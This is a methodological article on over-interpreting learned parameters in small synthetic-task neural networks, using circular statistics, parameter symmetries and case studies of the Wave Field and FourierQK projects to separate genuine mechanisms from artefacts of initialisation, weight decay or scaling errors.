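# Over-interpreting learned parameters in small synthetic-task experiments: when a pattern counts as a mechanism

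## What is the difference between a pattern in the parameters and a mechanism?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network turns an input into an output, a formula (the loss) measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm (the optimiser) adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats thousands of times. Researchers who want to know how networks work often train small ones on synthetic tasks, whose data come from a rule the researcher wrote. A popular one is modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. With ten digits there are only a hundred possible sums, and the researcher might train the network on seventy of them and test it on the other thirty.

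The parameters' values before training, called the initialisation, are usually at least partly random. A number called the seed fixes all the random choices in a run, so a new seed gives an independent run of the same experiment. Many of the networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their attention layers carry information between positions in a sequence, and each layer has several parallel units, called heads, with their own parameters.

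After training, the researcher can look for regularities in the parameters, such as evenly spread frequencies or phases that mostly lean to one side. Any such regularity is a pattern, whatever caused it. A mechanism is a set of parts of the trained network that produce a stated behaviour in a stated way, so that changing those parts changes the behaviour as the account predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a mechanism similarly, as the organisation of a model's internal activity that produces a particular behaviour. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The distinction between a pattern and a mechanism matters because a pattern can also be an artefact, a product of the set-up or the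 analysis that would have appeared even if the network had learned nothing from the task.

### One head and three numbers with names from physics

Wave Field is a language-model project by Avinash Badaramoni. A standard attention layer compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. In Wave Field, as Badaramoni (2026) explains in *how wave propagation replaces attention*, each head has a curve instead, its kernel:

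$$k(t) = e^{-\alpha t}\cos(\omega t + \varphi)$$

Here $t$ is a distance along the sequence and $k(t)$ is the weight given to a signal from that distance. The frequency $\omega$ sets how fast the wave repeats, the damping $\alpha$ sets how quickly it dies away, and the phase $\varphi$ sets how far it is shifted.

The same phase can shift a kernel's oscillation by different amounts in different heads. One of the project's trained heads has $\omega = 0.23$ and $\alpha = 0.17$. With a phase of zero, its kernel starts at 1, falls to about 0.17 at $t = 5$, crosses zero near $t = 6.8$ and is about −0.12 at $t = 10$, so a signal from that far away enters with its sign reversed. A phase of 0.2 radians would shift the oscillation towards smaller $t$ by $\varphi/\omega$, or 0.87 units, and move the crossing to about 6.0. In a head with $\omega = 4.27$, the same phase would shift the oscillation by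 only 0.05 units.

State-space models, an established family of sequence models, use the same kind of kernel as Wave Field. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) gives each component of the kernel one complex number, whose real part controls the decay and whose imaginary part controls the frequency of oscillation. "Frequency" and "damping" are therefore correct descriptions of the curve, which is a large part of why readers are tempted to read too much into them. Most parameters in a network are unnamed entries in a large matrix, but these few have names and units, and their effect on the curve can be plotted.

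Badaramoni claims much more than the curve shows. In *variable heads self-organize* (2026), Badaramoni lists the learned frequencies of twelve heads and assigns the slow ones to document-level topics and the fast ones to local grammar. Badaramoni writes, "Each head's role is encoded in three numbers", and "Nobody assigns these roles." The home page, Wave Field Lab's *Rethinking attention with wave physics*, calls each head "a damped oscillator". Badaramoni reports probing the slowest head on long documents and finding that it tracked topics and the referents of pronouns, but the post gives no measurements. The claim about heads' roles is bold because, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles.

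Even a head's reach can't be worked out from its damping alone, because converting $\alpha$ to a distance in tokens also requires the unit of $t$, which the post doesn't give. According to the post, the slowest head, with $\alpha = 0.17$, reaches thousands of tokens before its amplitude falls below 1% of the peak. Since $e^{-0.17t}$ falls to 1% at $t \approx 27$, one unit of $t$ would have to span many dozens of tokens. The fastest head, with $\alpha = 1.20$, falls to 1% at $t \approx 3.8$, so if the two heads share a unit, it should reach about a seventh as far, which is hundreds of tokens. The post has it decaying within a few dozen, though perhaps by a looser threshold than 1%.

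Trusting a component's name is an old habit. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programs with parts named "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term that *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revives. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe two ways a word can imply a conclusion without support. A new technical term can have a suggestive everyday meaning, or an author can use a precise technical term loosely. Physics vocabulary mostly carries the second risk, since "resonance" and "spontaneous symmetry breaking" have exact definitions that a result can fail to meet. Lipton and Steinhardt still accept analogy, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique, for speculating at length about sexual reproduction inside a section marked "Motivation".

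Physics language sometimes comes with a testable claim. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) calls spontaneous symmetry breaking a key mechanism of deep learning and applies the term to the way parallel heads divide a task. It also states a condition that can be checked in training. Heads that all start with identical parameters stay identical, so the division needs randomness in the initial values.

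### Four claims that one number can carry

"The heads learned a phase of 0.2" can assert four different things, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is about *value*, such as that the parameter equals 0.2. Anyone with the trained network can check it, but it can still be wrong if someone mistook the unit or averaged angles as if they were ordinary numbers. Averaging over seeds can also mislead, because head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. For that reason, *Attention Is All You Need (to Avoid Spurious Oscillations)* (2026) matches heads by their measured reach and by how diffuse their attention is before pooling results from three independently trained models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) analyzed six seeds of one model on one task and found a different small set of heads each time, all in the first layer for one seed and all in late layers for the other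 five.

A claim about *origin* adds a cause: training on this task put the value there. It is false if the same value would have turned up anyway. The cleanest illustration comes from *Dynamical State-Space Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Prediction* (2026), whose model also contains decaying waves with learnable frequencies. For a cosine without a phase, the slope of $\cos(\omega t)$ with respect to $\omega$ is $-t\sin(\omega t)$, which is zero at $\omega = 0$. The optimiser gets no signal there, and a wave that starts at zero frequency stays at zero throughout training. Anyone who opened such a network afterwards and announced that it had "learned a non-oscillating component" would be announcing the initialisation. (The paper starts its frequencies away from zero for this reason.)

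Badaramoni's list raises the same suspicion. The twelve frequencies rise with the head number, from 0.23 at head 0 to 4.27 at head 11, and only head 10 is out of place. If the set-up had treated all heads alike, an order this tidy would appear in about one in six million runs. More likely, something other than training ordered the heads, such as starting frequencies that rose from head to head or a renumbering after training. Training may well have moved the values too, but the final values alone cannot show that "nobody assigns these roles", because that claim is about where the roles came from.

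To say that a network *needs* a parameter is to say that the trained network would do the task worse if the parameter were removed or given a different value. The usual test is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see what is lost. A learnable parameter can easily fail this test. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) compared state-space models that learned their decay rates and frequencies with models that kept them fixed at their starting values. On three benchmark tasks, the fixed versions had comparable or better test accuracy. But the starting values mattered. Models with poorly structured starting values had worse memory for past inputs, even after training, than models with well-structured ones had before training. A network can therefore depend on a parameter's value even when training did not produce that value.

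Badaramoni's post compares twelve heads of equal size with twelve of unequal size and finds the same quality within noise (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.7 for the equal heads and 24.5 for the unequal ones). Badaramoni calls this a negative result, then concludes that the wave parameters dominate a head's behaviour. They may, but both versions had learnable wave parameters and the comparison did not remove or replace any, so it does not test whether the heads need them.

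The strongest claim is about *role*, meaning that the parameter functions as the physical term implies. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the finding that a component matters from an account of what it does, because the same drop in performance can fit several accounts. They propose stating the operation in advance and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities should *not* change. For example, disabling the slow head that supposedly handles long-range connections should impair references across paragraphs but leave article–noun pairing mostly intact. If both suffer equally, the head matters to performance, but its role is not specific to long-range connections.

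Researchers often blur these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the methods behind them could establish. About half of the claims can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how one ranks the strength of verbs such as "encodes", which Badaramoni also uses. They attribute the mismatch more to an immature vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

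### An invented example: eight heads and a mean phase of 0.2

Suppose a researcher builds a small network with eight wave heads, starts all the phases near zero, and trains it with three seeds to predict the next value of a noisy periodic signal. The 24 learned phases have a mean of 0.2 radians, and the researcher writes that the network shows "spontaneous symmetry breaking". The term means that a symmetric set-up produces an asymmetric outcome, whose direction varies from run to run. The researcher presumably reasons that starting near zero is symmetric between positive and negative phases, and that training pushed the phases to one side.

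The measurement supports a claim about value. The phrase asserts an origin, and hints at a role. Several other stories fit the same number:

- Phases that drift at random will hardly ever average exactly zero. Heads in one run also share their data and their loss, so the 24 phases may amount to little more than three observations.
- The starting phases were near zero but leaned positive, and training left the lean in place.
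- The loss barely depends on the phases, and the optimiser pushed them one way for reasons unrelated to the signal.
- The architecture never treated the two signs alike. With $\omega$ and $t$ both positive, $\cos(\omega t + 0.2)$ and $\cos(\omega t - 0.2)$ are different curves.
- The data favour one direction, or information about the correct answers leaked into the inputs.
- A phase near 0.2 helps to predict this particular signal, and training found it. The task did then shape the value, but nothing about the outcome was spontaneous.
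- The mean describes none of the heads. Two of them might have large phases while six stayed where they began.
- The set-up was symmetric, and the symmetry did break.

Several of these could hold together, and a mean of 0.2 does not choose among them.

### Why synthetic tasks are still worth the trouble

Small synthetic experiments are a good place to look for mechanisms because alternative explanations are easiest to check there. The researcher knows the rule behind the task, can run the experiment many times and can inspect the whole model.

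In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) makes this case with transformers of about 12,000 parameters and tasks of about a hundred possible inputs. Knowing the rule makes exact predictions possible. If the training data leave out whole rows of an addition table, the remaining rows don't determine the missing entries, and one can compute the best test score any network could achieve, which is 100% with no rows missing and 71%, 43% and 14% with one, two and three missing. In 144 runs, some with much larger networks, no final accuracy was significantly above its ceiling. A genuine excess would have pointed to leaked data or a faulty test. But when Ootani used each run's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy, four spurious violations appeared, because the highest of about 150 scores on a 30-item test is partly luck.

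Fast runs matter because the result of a single run is fragile. Ootani studies grokking, in which a network starts to get unseen cases right long after it has fitted the training data. Changing only how the computing environment handles rounding flips whether a run groks for 16–19% of seeds, while the overall success rate stays statistically the same. A researcher who can run hundreds of seeds in a few minutes can report that rate. Because the networks are small, the researcher can also directly inspect every weight and every head's behaviour on every possible input.

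Artificial tasks can also enlarge the differences researchers are trying to measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports differences between architectures as large as 90% against 5%, whereas experiments on real-world data often show differences of about 2% that are hard to distinguish from noise. Even so, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on one of its harder tasks, where each model was trained with two seeds and four learning rates.

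A mechanism found in a small transformer may not carry over to a large language model. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested the predictions of seven theories on small task-specific transformers and on frontier language models. The pretrained language models behaved differently from the small transformers trained from scratch, which suggests that explaining the large models requires accounting for their data and training as well as their architecture.

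## What can an average of learned phases or frequencies show?

The phases in the invented eight-head network had a mean of 0.2 radians, about 11°. Before looking for a cause, a researcher should check that the mean describes the phases. Phases are angles, and an ordinary average of angles can be badly misleading. Even a correctly computed average can depend on conventions that don't affect the network's output.

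### Averaging angles

Suppose four heads have phases of 350°, 10°, 20° and 340°. All four lie within 20° of zero, but their ordinary mean is 180°, the opposite direction. If the researcher had written 350° as −10° and 340° as −20°, the mean would have been 0°. *Circular data in biology* (Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper, 2018) gives the same warning about compass bearings and times of day, since 355° is much nearer to 5° than to 330°.

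The ordinary mean of learned phases can easily mislead because optimisers usually let a phase run past a full turn. For example, three heads with phases of 0.1, 0.1 and 6.4 radians have an ordinary mean of 2.2. But 6.4 is a full turn plus about 0.12, so all three phases are nearly equal.

The standard remedy is to draw each phase as an arrow of length one and average the arrows. For $n$ phases,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\varphi_j,\qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sin\varphi_j,\qquad R = \sqrt{C^2+S^2}$$

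The average arrow has horizontal part $C$ and vertical part $S$. Its direction is the circular mean, and its length $R$, called the resultant length, measures how closely the phases agree. $R$ is 1 if all the phases are equal and 0 if the arrows cancel. In the example, the cosines average 0.96 and the sines cancel, so the circular mean is 0° and $R$ is about 0.96.

When phases sit close together and none has wrapped around, the ordinary mean is nearly right. The invented researcher's phases started near zero, and if they all stayed there, 0.2 is a fair summary. When $R$ is close to zero, software will still return a circular mean, but a small change in one phase can move that mean far around the circle.

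### How large R gets by chance

Random phases almost never cancel exactly, so $R$ comes out positive even when the phases have nothing in common. Adding up $n$ arrows with random directions amounts to taking a random walk of $n$ steps in the plane. Borwein, Straub and colleagues (2011), in *Densities of short uniform random walks*, trace the study of such walks to the statistician Karl Pearson, who wanted to know how far from the start they end. Lord Rayleigh showed that the probability density of the distance $x$ quickly approaches

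$$\frac{2x}{n}\,e^{-x^2/n}$$

as $n$ grows. Since $x = nR$, it follows that random phases give an average $R$ of about $0.89/\sqrt{n}$, and that $R$ exceeds a value $r$ with probability of about $e^{-nr^2}$.

For eight random phases, $R$ averages 0.31 and must exceed about 0.61 to be unusual at the 5% level. (A small-sample formula in *Source code for pingouin.circular* (Vallat, 2018) gives 0.60.) An $R$ of 0.4 across eight heads is therefore not unusual. With 24 phases, the average falls to 0.18 and the threshold to 0.35, but only if the phases are independent, and phases from heads in the same run are not.

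Comparing $R$ with these chance values is the Rayleigh test. Landler and colleagues compared it with several alternatives in simulations and still recommend it for detecting a single cluster whose direction nobody predicted. The test's null model is that each phase is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, which is the wrong null model for the invented network. If the network's 24 phases started around zero with a spread of 0.1 radians, $R$ was about 0.995 before the first training step, and the test would already have given a tiny p-value because of the initialisation.

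A researcher who predicted a direction in advance can use a variant called the V-test, which is more sensitive. But a significant V-test does not show that the phases point in the predicted direction. In the simulations, it was often significant even when the true direction was 45° away, so Landler and colleagues insist on also reporting a confidence interval for the mean direction.

The Rayleigh test also misses some obvious patterns. If four heads have a phase of 0° and four have 180°, the arrows cancel and $R$ is zero, just as it would be for eight evenly spread phases. Doubling every angle solves this, because 0° stays at 0° and 180° becomes 360°, which is the same direction. Landler and colleagues found that doubling followed by a Rayleigh test was the most sensitive method for two equal, opposite clusters, but the researcher has to decide to double the angles before looking at the data.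 The Hermans–Rasson test needs no doubling, and Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2019), in *The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test*, found it almost as sensitive as the Rayleigh test for a single cluster.

A small $R$ also does not mean that the phases are unused, because networks that learn modular addition can depend on phases that point in all directions.

### Different numbers, same function

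An average of learned parameters is informative only if different parameter values make the network compute different functions, and often they don't. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how a network's possible parameter settings fall into classes, each containing many settings that compute the same function. For example, the softmax formula turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The adjustable offsets in those scores could therefore average 0 or 500 without affecting the output.

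Different parameter values can also describe the same wave $A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$, where $A$ is the amplitude. Each row of this table gives two such descriptions and the result of averaging them.

| Equivalent descriptions | Example | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| $(\omega,\varphi)$ and $(-\omega,-\varphi)$ | (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) | Frequency 0 and phase 0, a constant |
| $(A,\varphi)$ and $(-A,\varphi+\pi)$ | (1, 0.2) and (−1, 3.34) | Amplitude 0, no wave at all |
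| $\omega$ and $\omega+2\pi$, at whole-number $t$ | 1 and 7.28 | 4.14, a different wave |

The first row holds because cos(−x) = cos(x). The second holds because shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign, and a negative amplitude reverses it back. Ordinary networks have a similar, well-known ambiguity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes networks in which flipping the sign of every weight into a unit and every weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

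If a linear layer follows a head, the weights that multiply the head's output can act as the wave's amplitude. Two heads with phases half a turn apart may then contribute identically to the network's output if those weights have opposite signs, but a researcher who looks only at the phases would report maximal disagreement.

The third row applies when $t$ takes only whole-number values, as token positions do. Adding a full turn between one position and the next doesn't change the values at those positions. Combined with the first row, this means that every frequency has an equivalent between 0 and $\pi$. The frequencies in Badaramoni's Wave Field list are probably unambiguous in this respect, because the reach Badaramoni reports implies that $t$ advances by much less than one unit per token. If $t$ advanced one unit per token, the fastest head, with $\omega = 4.27$, would be equivalent to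 one with $\omega = 2.01$ and its phase reversed.

Phases also depend on which position counts as zero. If a researcher renumbers a sequence so that the old position 1 becomes position 0, the wave $\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ becomes $\cos(\omega t+\varphi+\omega)$, and each head's phase increases by that head's frequency. Eight heads with phases of zero and a mean frequency of 0.2 would then have a mean phase of 0.2, although nothing in the network has changed.

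Renumbering the positions can also change $R$, so whether heads appear to "agree on a phase" can depend on whether positions are counted from zero or from one. Suppose eight heads all have a phase of zero, with frequencies of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 4.0. Then $R$ is 1, which is perfect agreement. Shifting the numbering by one position makes each head's phase equal to its frequency, and $R$ falls to 0.46, which is well within the range of chance.

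The problem extends well beyond waves. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Researchers often summarize such a layer by tabulating which inputs produce similar activity in it. The paper found that two networks with more units than they need can compute exactly the same function while their tables are nearly uncorrelated. It also found that two networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated tables.

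### Fixing a convention, or avoiding the need for one

One remedy is to choose a single description for each wave before averaging. For waves at whole-number positions, a workable convention is:

1. State which position is $t = 0$.
2. Add or subtract multiples of $2\pi$ until $\omega$ lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.
3. If $\omega$ is negative, reverse the signs of both $\omega$ and $\varphi$.
4. If $A$ is negative, make it positive and add $\pi$ to $\varphi$.

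The phases then still need circular statistics. The convention fails at $\omega = 0$, because the wave is a constant that depends only on the product $A\cos\varphi$.

Choosing standard representatives of the weights doesn't have to interfere with training. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) chose them only after training, when examining the weights. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) also maps networks to canonical representations, to make learning from their weights more efficient.

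Under such a convention, though, similar waves can be assigned phases at opposite ends of the allowed range. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) removes the half-turn ambiguity in networks of sine units by restricting each unit's bias, which acts as its phase, to the range from −90° to 90°. A phase of 89° then stays the same, but 91° becomes −89° with the amplitude reversed. The two waves are almost identical, but the ordinary mean of their restricted phases is 0°. Doubling the angles helps here too, since adding half a turn to a phase adds a full turn to its double. The doubled phases are 178° and −178°, and their circular mean is 180°. Half of that is 90°, which is midway between the original phases of 89° and 91°.

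The other remedy is to average a quantity that is the same under every equivalent description, such as the height of the wave at a chosen distance or the position of a crest. For an undamped wave with positive amplitude, the crests are at $t = -\varphi/\omega$, plus or minus any whole number of periods. Renumbering the sequence moves all the crests by the same amount, so the distances between different heads' crests don't change. Crest positions are also more useful than phases. The same phase shifts a slow wave further than a fast one, so an average phase is a poor measure of how far the heads have shifted anything.

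### Averages of frequencies

Averaging frequencies can also mislead, even though they are not angles. Badaramoni's slowest and fastest heads have frequencies of 0.23 and 4.27, which correspond to periods ($2\pi/\omega$) of 27.3 and 1.5. The result depends on whether one averages the frequencies, the periods or the logarithms of either.

| What is averaged | Resulting frequency | Resulting period |
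|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| Logarithm of frequency or period | 0.99 | 6.3 |
| Period | 0.44 | 14.4 |

The typical period is five times longer by one averaging method than by another. The mean frequency depends mostly on the fast heads, and the mean period mostly on the slow ones. Averaging the logarithms treats doubling and halving alike and gives the same answer for frequencies and periods, so it is a sensible default when the values span a wide range.

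Choosing to average frequencies or periods can even reverse a conclusion about training. Suppose two heads both start at $\omega = 1$ and end at 0.5 and 1.7. Their mean frequency rises from 1 to 1.1, so a researcher might report that the network moved towards faster waves. Their mean period also rises, from 6.3 to 8.1, so another might report that it moved towards slower ones. Neither average shows that the two heads' frequencies moved apart.

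The mean can also fall between clusters. If four heads learn $\omega = 0.5$ and four learn $\omega = 3.5$, the mean is 2.0, a frequency that no head has. If the training signal also happened to have a frequency of 2.0, a researcher who saw only the mean might wrongly conclude that the heads had learned the signal's frequency.

### Scores that cannot be negative

A researcher who notices positive and negative phases cancelling may decide to average their sizes, $|\varphi|$, instead. This average is above zero even for pure noise. If the phases are normally distributed around zero with spread $\sigma$ (the standard deviation), the mean of $|\varphi|$ is

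$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Adding more heads or seeds doesn't help, because with noise alone the mean of $\varphi$ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the mean of $|\varphi|$ settles at 0.8σ. In the invented example, if 0.2 had been the mean *size* of the 24 phases, noise with a spread of 0.25 radians would account for all of it. An ordinary significance test would still put the result more than six standard errors from zero, which is the wrong baseline because noise never produces a mean size of zero.

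The same goes for variances, for the distance a parameter has moved from its starting value, and for $R$. $R$ has a simple correction. When the phases are random and independent, $R^2$ averages $1/n$, so $(nR^2-1)/(n-1)$ averages zero, and it still equals 1 when all the phases agree.

An analysis of learned wavelets shows how such a score can mislead. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation that a program slides along a signal to pick out detail at a given scale. *WavSpA* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes transformers that convert a sequence into wavelet coefficients, apply attention to them and convert the result back. The best version used learnable wavelets. On ListOps, a task with long sequences of mathematical operations, each layer learned 128 wavelets of 40 numbers each, all starting from a standard asymmetric design called Daubechies-20.

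Zhuang and colleagues gave each wavelet an asymmetry score. They scaled the wavelet to unit length, subtracted its mirror image (which they call the "transpose") and added up the absolute differences, so a perfectly symmetric wavelet scores zero. The learned wavelets were on average almost always less symmetric than Daubechies-20, and the scores varied more in deeper layers. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that making wavelets learnable is important because the optimal design varies across layers and dimensions.

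The score alone can't support that conclusion. It is never negative, and a wavelet gets the same score as its mirror image, so a high average does not mean that the wavelets lean the same way. A symmetric burst also counts as asymmetric if it sits off-centre among the 40 numbers. Most seriously, random changes tend to raise the score. Forty random numbers, scaled to unit length, score about 7.1 on average, while Daubechies-20 scores a little under 6, so wavelets that had only drifted at random from their starting point would also tend to look less symmetric than Daubechies-20.

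Zhuang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they compared the asymmetry scores with the starting value instead of zero. They also tested the starting shape directly: accuracy on ListOps was 55.4% with the Daubechies start, 45.9% with random starting values and 44.65% with a damped wave. These results are much better evidence than the asymmetry scores that the wavelets' shape matters, though they concern only the starting shape. To interpret the scores, one would need to know how asymmetric the wavelets become if they move as far from their starting shape for reasons unrelated to the task.

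### What to plot instead of a mean

With eight heads and three seeds, there are only 24 phases, so a reader can look at all of them. A good plot shows each phase as a dot on a circle, with one ring per seed and a line back to the head's starting phase. The reader can then distinguish a general tendency toward one direction from two opposite clusters or a single stray head, and can see which phases never moved. Dot size can show amplitude, because a head's phase has little effect when its amplitude is almost zero.

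Plotting phase against frequency reveals shifts in the numbering of positions. In the example where renumbering cut $R$ from 1 to 0.46, the eight points fall on a straight line whose slope is the size of the shift. Someone who saw only $R$ would have concluded that the phases were random.

Frequencies are best plotted on a logarithmic axis, with one row per seed and the starting values marked. For a score that can't be negative, the useful plot is a histogram of the values that noise produces, with the observed value drawn on top.

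If there is room for only one figure, it should probably plot each head's $k(t)$, multiplied by its amplitude, against $t$. Equivalent parameter values give the same curve, so the reader doesn't need to know which convention the researcher chose.

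## Did the task shape the learned value, or did the starting value, the optimiser or leaked data?

An accurate summary of learned frequencies doesn't show where they came from. They may still be close to the values the researcher chose before training, or a routine part of the optimiser may have moved them. If the task moved them, it may have been easier than the researcher intended because the answers had leaked into the inputs. All three possibilities arise in FourierQK, a modified transformer by Athanasios Zeris, an independent researcher in Athens. Zeris published the first results in July 2026 and a follow-up in October, and reported enough failed variants and corrections for a reader to work out much of what happened.

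### What FourierQK does

In an attention layer, every position in a text has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The layer multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The higher this score, the more information passes from the second position to the first. FourierQK filters the queries and keys along the text before it computes the scores:

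1. It treats each entry of the queries as a signal running along the 256 positions of a passage, and a Fourier transform splits that signal into waves. A wave that completes $b$ cycles per passage belongs to bin $b$, so bin 4 has a period of 64 positions.
2. It multiplies each wave by $w(b)=e^{-(b-f)^2/2\sigma^2}$, which keeps the waves near the learned frequency $f$ and removes the rest. The width $\sigma$ is 2 bins.
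3. It adds the remaining waves back together. The keys go through the same steps.

Zeris trained networks of about five million parameters to predict the next character in 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. The typical probability that a network gives to the correct character is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. Standard attention had a loss of 1.474 (a probability of 23%). One learned frequency reduced the loss to 0.608 (54%), and four reduced it to 0.309 (73%).

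The four frequencies had periods of 49, 27, 10 and 6 characters. Zeris links them to paragraphs, sub-paragraphs, phrases and words, but calls this linguistic reading speculative. The names also suggest longer stretches of text than the periods cover. A period of 49 characters is much closer to a line of verse than to a paragraph, since "To be, or not to be, that is the question" has 41 characters.

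### The frequencies started out spread from slow to fast

Before training, Zeris set the four frequencies to bins 4, 16, 32 and 64, chosen to span linguistic scales. They ended at 5.2, 9.7, 25.5 and 44.7. The follow-up, *FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026), describes the result as "a learned near-dyadic frequency hierarchy emerging from gradient descent". Dyadic means spaced by doublings, and the starting values were all powers of two, so the hierarchy was there before training began.

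Networks with a single frequency are easier to interpret. In one, the frequency started at bin 4 and stayed near 4. In another, it started at bin 32 and ended near 27. If a period of about 64 characters suited the text best and training could find it, both should have ended near bin 4. In a later series of runs, Zeris found that the learned frequency stayed at about 4.1 in all six layers from the first step to the last.

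Zeris also trained a network with the frequency fixed at bin 4. Its loss was 0.620, compared with 0.608 for the learned version. Three seeds of the learned version differed by slightly more than that (0.629 to 0.645), so learning the frequency contributed little or nothing. Bin 4 could still be the best choice, which would explain why a frequency that started there stayed there. If so, the run from bin 32 shows that training can't find the best choice from elsewhere.

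One of Zeris's failed variants supports the same point. It used wavelets that covered only earlier characters and had a learnable scale, starting at 8 characters. Training moved the scale to between 5 and 7, with a loss of 1.563. Fixed scales of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 all gave a lower loss, and 32 gave the lowest, at 1.487. Zeris concludes that gradient descent had settled in a local optimum, which is surely right and is a good reason to doubt that the learned frequencies in the main experiment were the best available.

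### Why gradients rarely carry a frequency far

The filter in FourierQK is narrow, so its gradient depends almost entirely on nearby waves. The weight on bin $b$ changes with $f$ at a rate of $w(b)(b-f)/\sigma^2$. This rate is largest for bins 2 away from $f$. It is about 450 times smaller for a bin 8 away, and more than six million times smaller for a bin 12 away, which is the distance from bin 4 to bin 16. The optimiser rescales small gradients, so even a distant wave can move $f$, but only if the gradient from nearby waves doesn't outweigh its own.

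Learning a frequency is also hard without a narrow filter. Suppose a network has to match $\cos(\omega t)$ over $N$ steps using $\cos(\hat\omega t)$, and only $\hat\omega$ can change. In the mean squared error, each squared cosine averages ½. The product of the two cosines leaves a wave at the difference of their frequencies, plus one at the sum, which averages out to almost nothing. With $\Delta=\hat\omega-\omega$, this gives

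$$E \approx 1-\frac{\sin(N\Delta)}{N\Delta}$$

The error is zero when the frequencies match and rises to a peak of about 1.2 when they differ by 0.7 bins. Beyond that it oscillates around 1, with a local minimum roughly every bin. Gradient descent that starts with a difference of more than about 0.7 bins will therefore usually end in the nearest local minimum instead of reaching the match. If the amplitude and phase can also adjust, this limit increases to only about one bin.

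Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, found much the same shape for three different measures of error. A longer signal makes the ripples smaller, but it also flattens the error away from the target, so the gradient there barely indicates where the target is. When they fitted mixtures of ordinary sinusoids by gradient descent, the error barely fell in 100,000 steps. Engineers usually do a rough search first, then refine the result with a gradient-based method. Hayes and colleagues instead let the wave decay as well as oscillate, so the optimiser can damp it, change its frequency and then restore its strength. The kernels in Wave Field also decay, so their frequencies may be easier to learn than those of pure sinusoids.

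State-space models show a similar dependence on the starting value. In a toy example from *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (2024), a single movable peak had to fit a target with two peaks and small noise between them. Whether the movable peak went left or right depended on where it started, and when it started at a low frequency, it rarely reached the high-frequency one.

The length of training also limited how far FourierQK's frequencies could move. FourierQK shares its settings with an earlier paper by Zeris, *Energy-Gated Attention* (2026), which trains for 5,000 steps with a learning rate that climbs to 0.0003 over the first 300 and then falls along a cosine curve. The optimiser is a form of Adam, which changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, or about 0.75 over the whole run. Zeris trains the logarithm of the frequency, so a frequency can grow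 or shrink by a factor of at most about $e^{0.75}$, or 2.1. The slowest frequency started with a period of 64 characters and had to end between 30 and 136, whatever the text contained. The fastest started with a period of 4 and couldn't exceed about 8.5. Zeris's choice of starting values therefore largely settled which frequency would count as the paragraph and which as the word.

### Weight decay and a scaling error

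Zeris's version of Adam also multiplies each parameter by slightly less than 1 at every step, regardless of the data. This is weight decay, a standard way to discourage large weights. If the parameter is the logarithm of a frequency in bins, decay pulls the frequency towards bin 1, whose logarithm is zero. Zeris found that this decay had caused an apparent "migration" of a learned frequency in earlier runs, and reported the correction. In the later runs where the frequency stayed at 4.1, Zeris had exempted it from decay.

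Zeris doesn't say whether the four-frequency run had the same problem. A second correction provides some evidence. Attention normally divides each score by the square root of the head size to keep the scores moderate. With a head size of 32, the July code did this twice for the filtered networks, which made their scores nearly six times too small and their attention too evenly spread.

This error also explains a mismatch in the July results. Zeris presents the loss of 0.608 as confirmed by three seeds with a mean of 0.236, but 0.608 comes from the faulty code and 0.236 from the corrected code. The right comparison for 0.608 is the three-seed mean from the faulty code, which was 0.637.

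The next table compares the four learned frequencies, before and after the scaling correction, with the values that decay alone would have produced. The second column assumes the shared training settings, including a decay strength of 0.1, which would shrink each frequency's logarithm to about 93% of its starting value.

| Starting bin | Decay alone | July result | Corrected scaling, mean of three seeds |
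|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| 32 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| 64 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 51.2 |

Decay alone would explain nearly all the movement of the two fastest frequencies in July. It can't explain why the slowest rose, or why the second fell much further than decay would have taken it. Decay may have contributed, but something else also affected those two frequencies.

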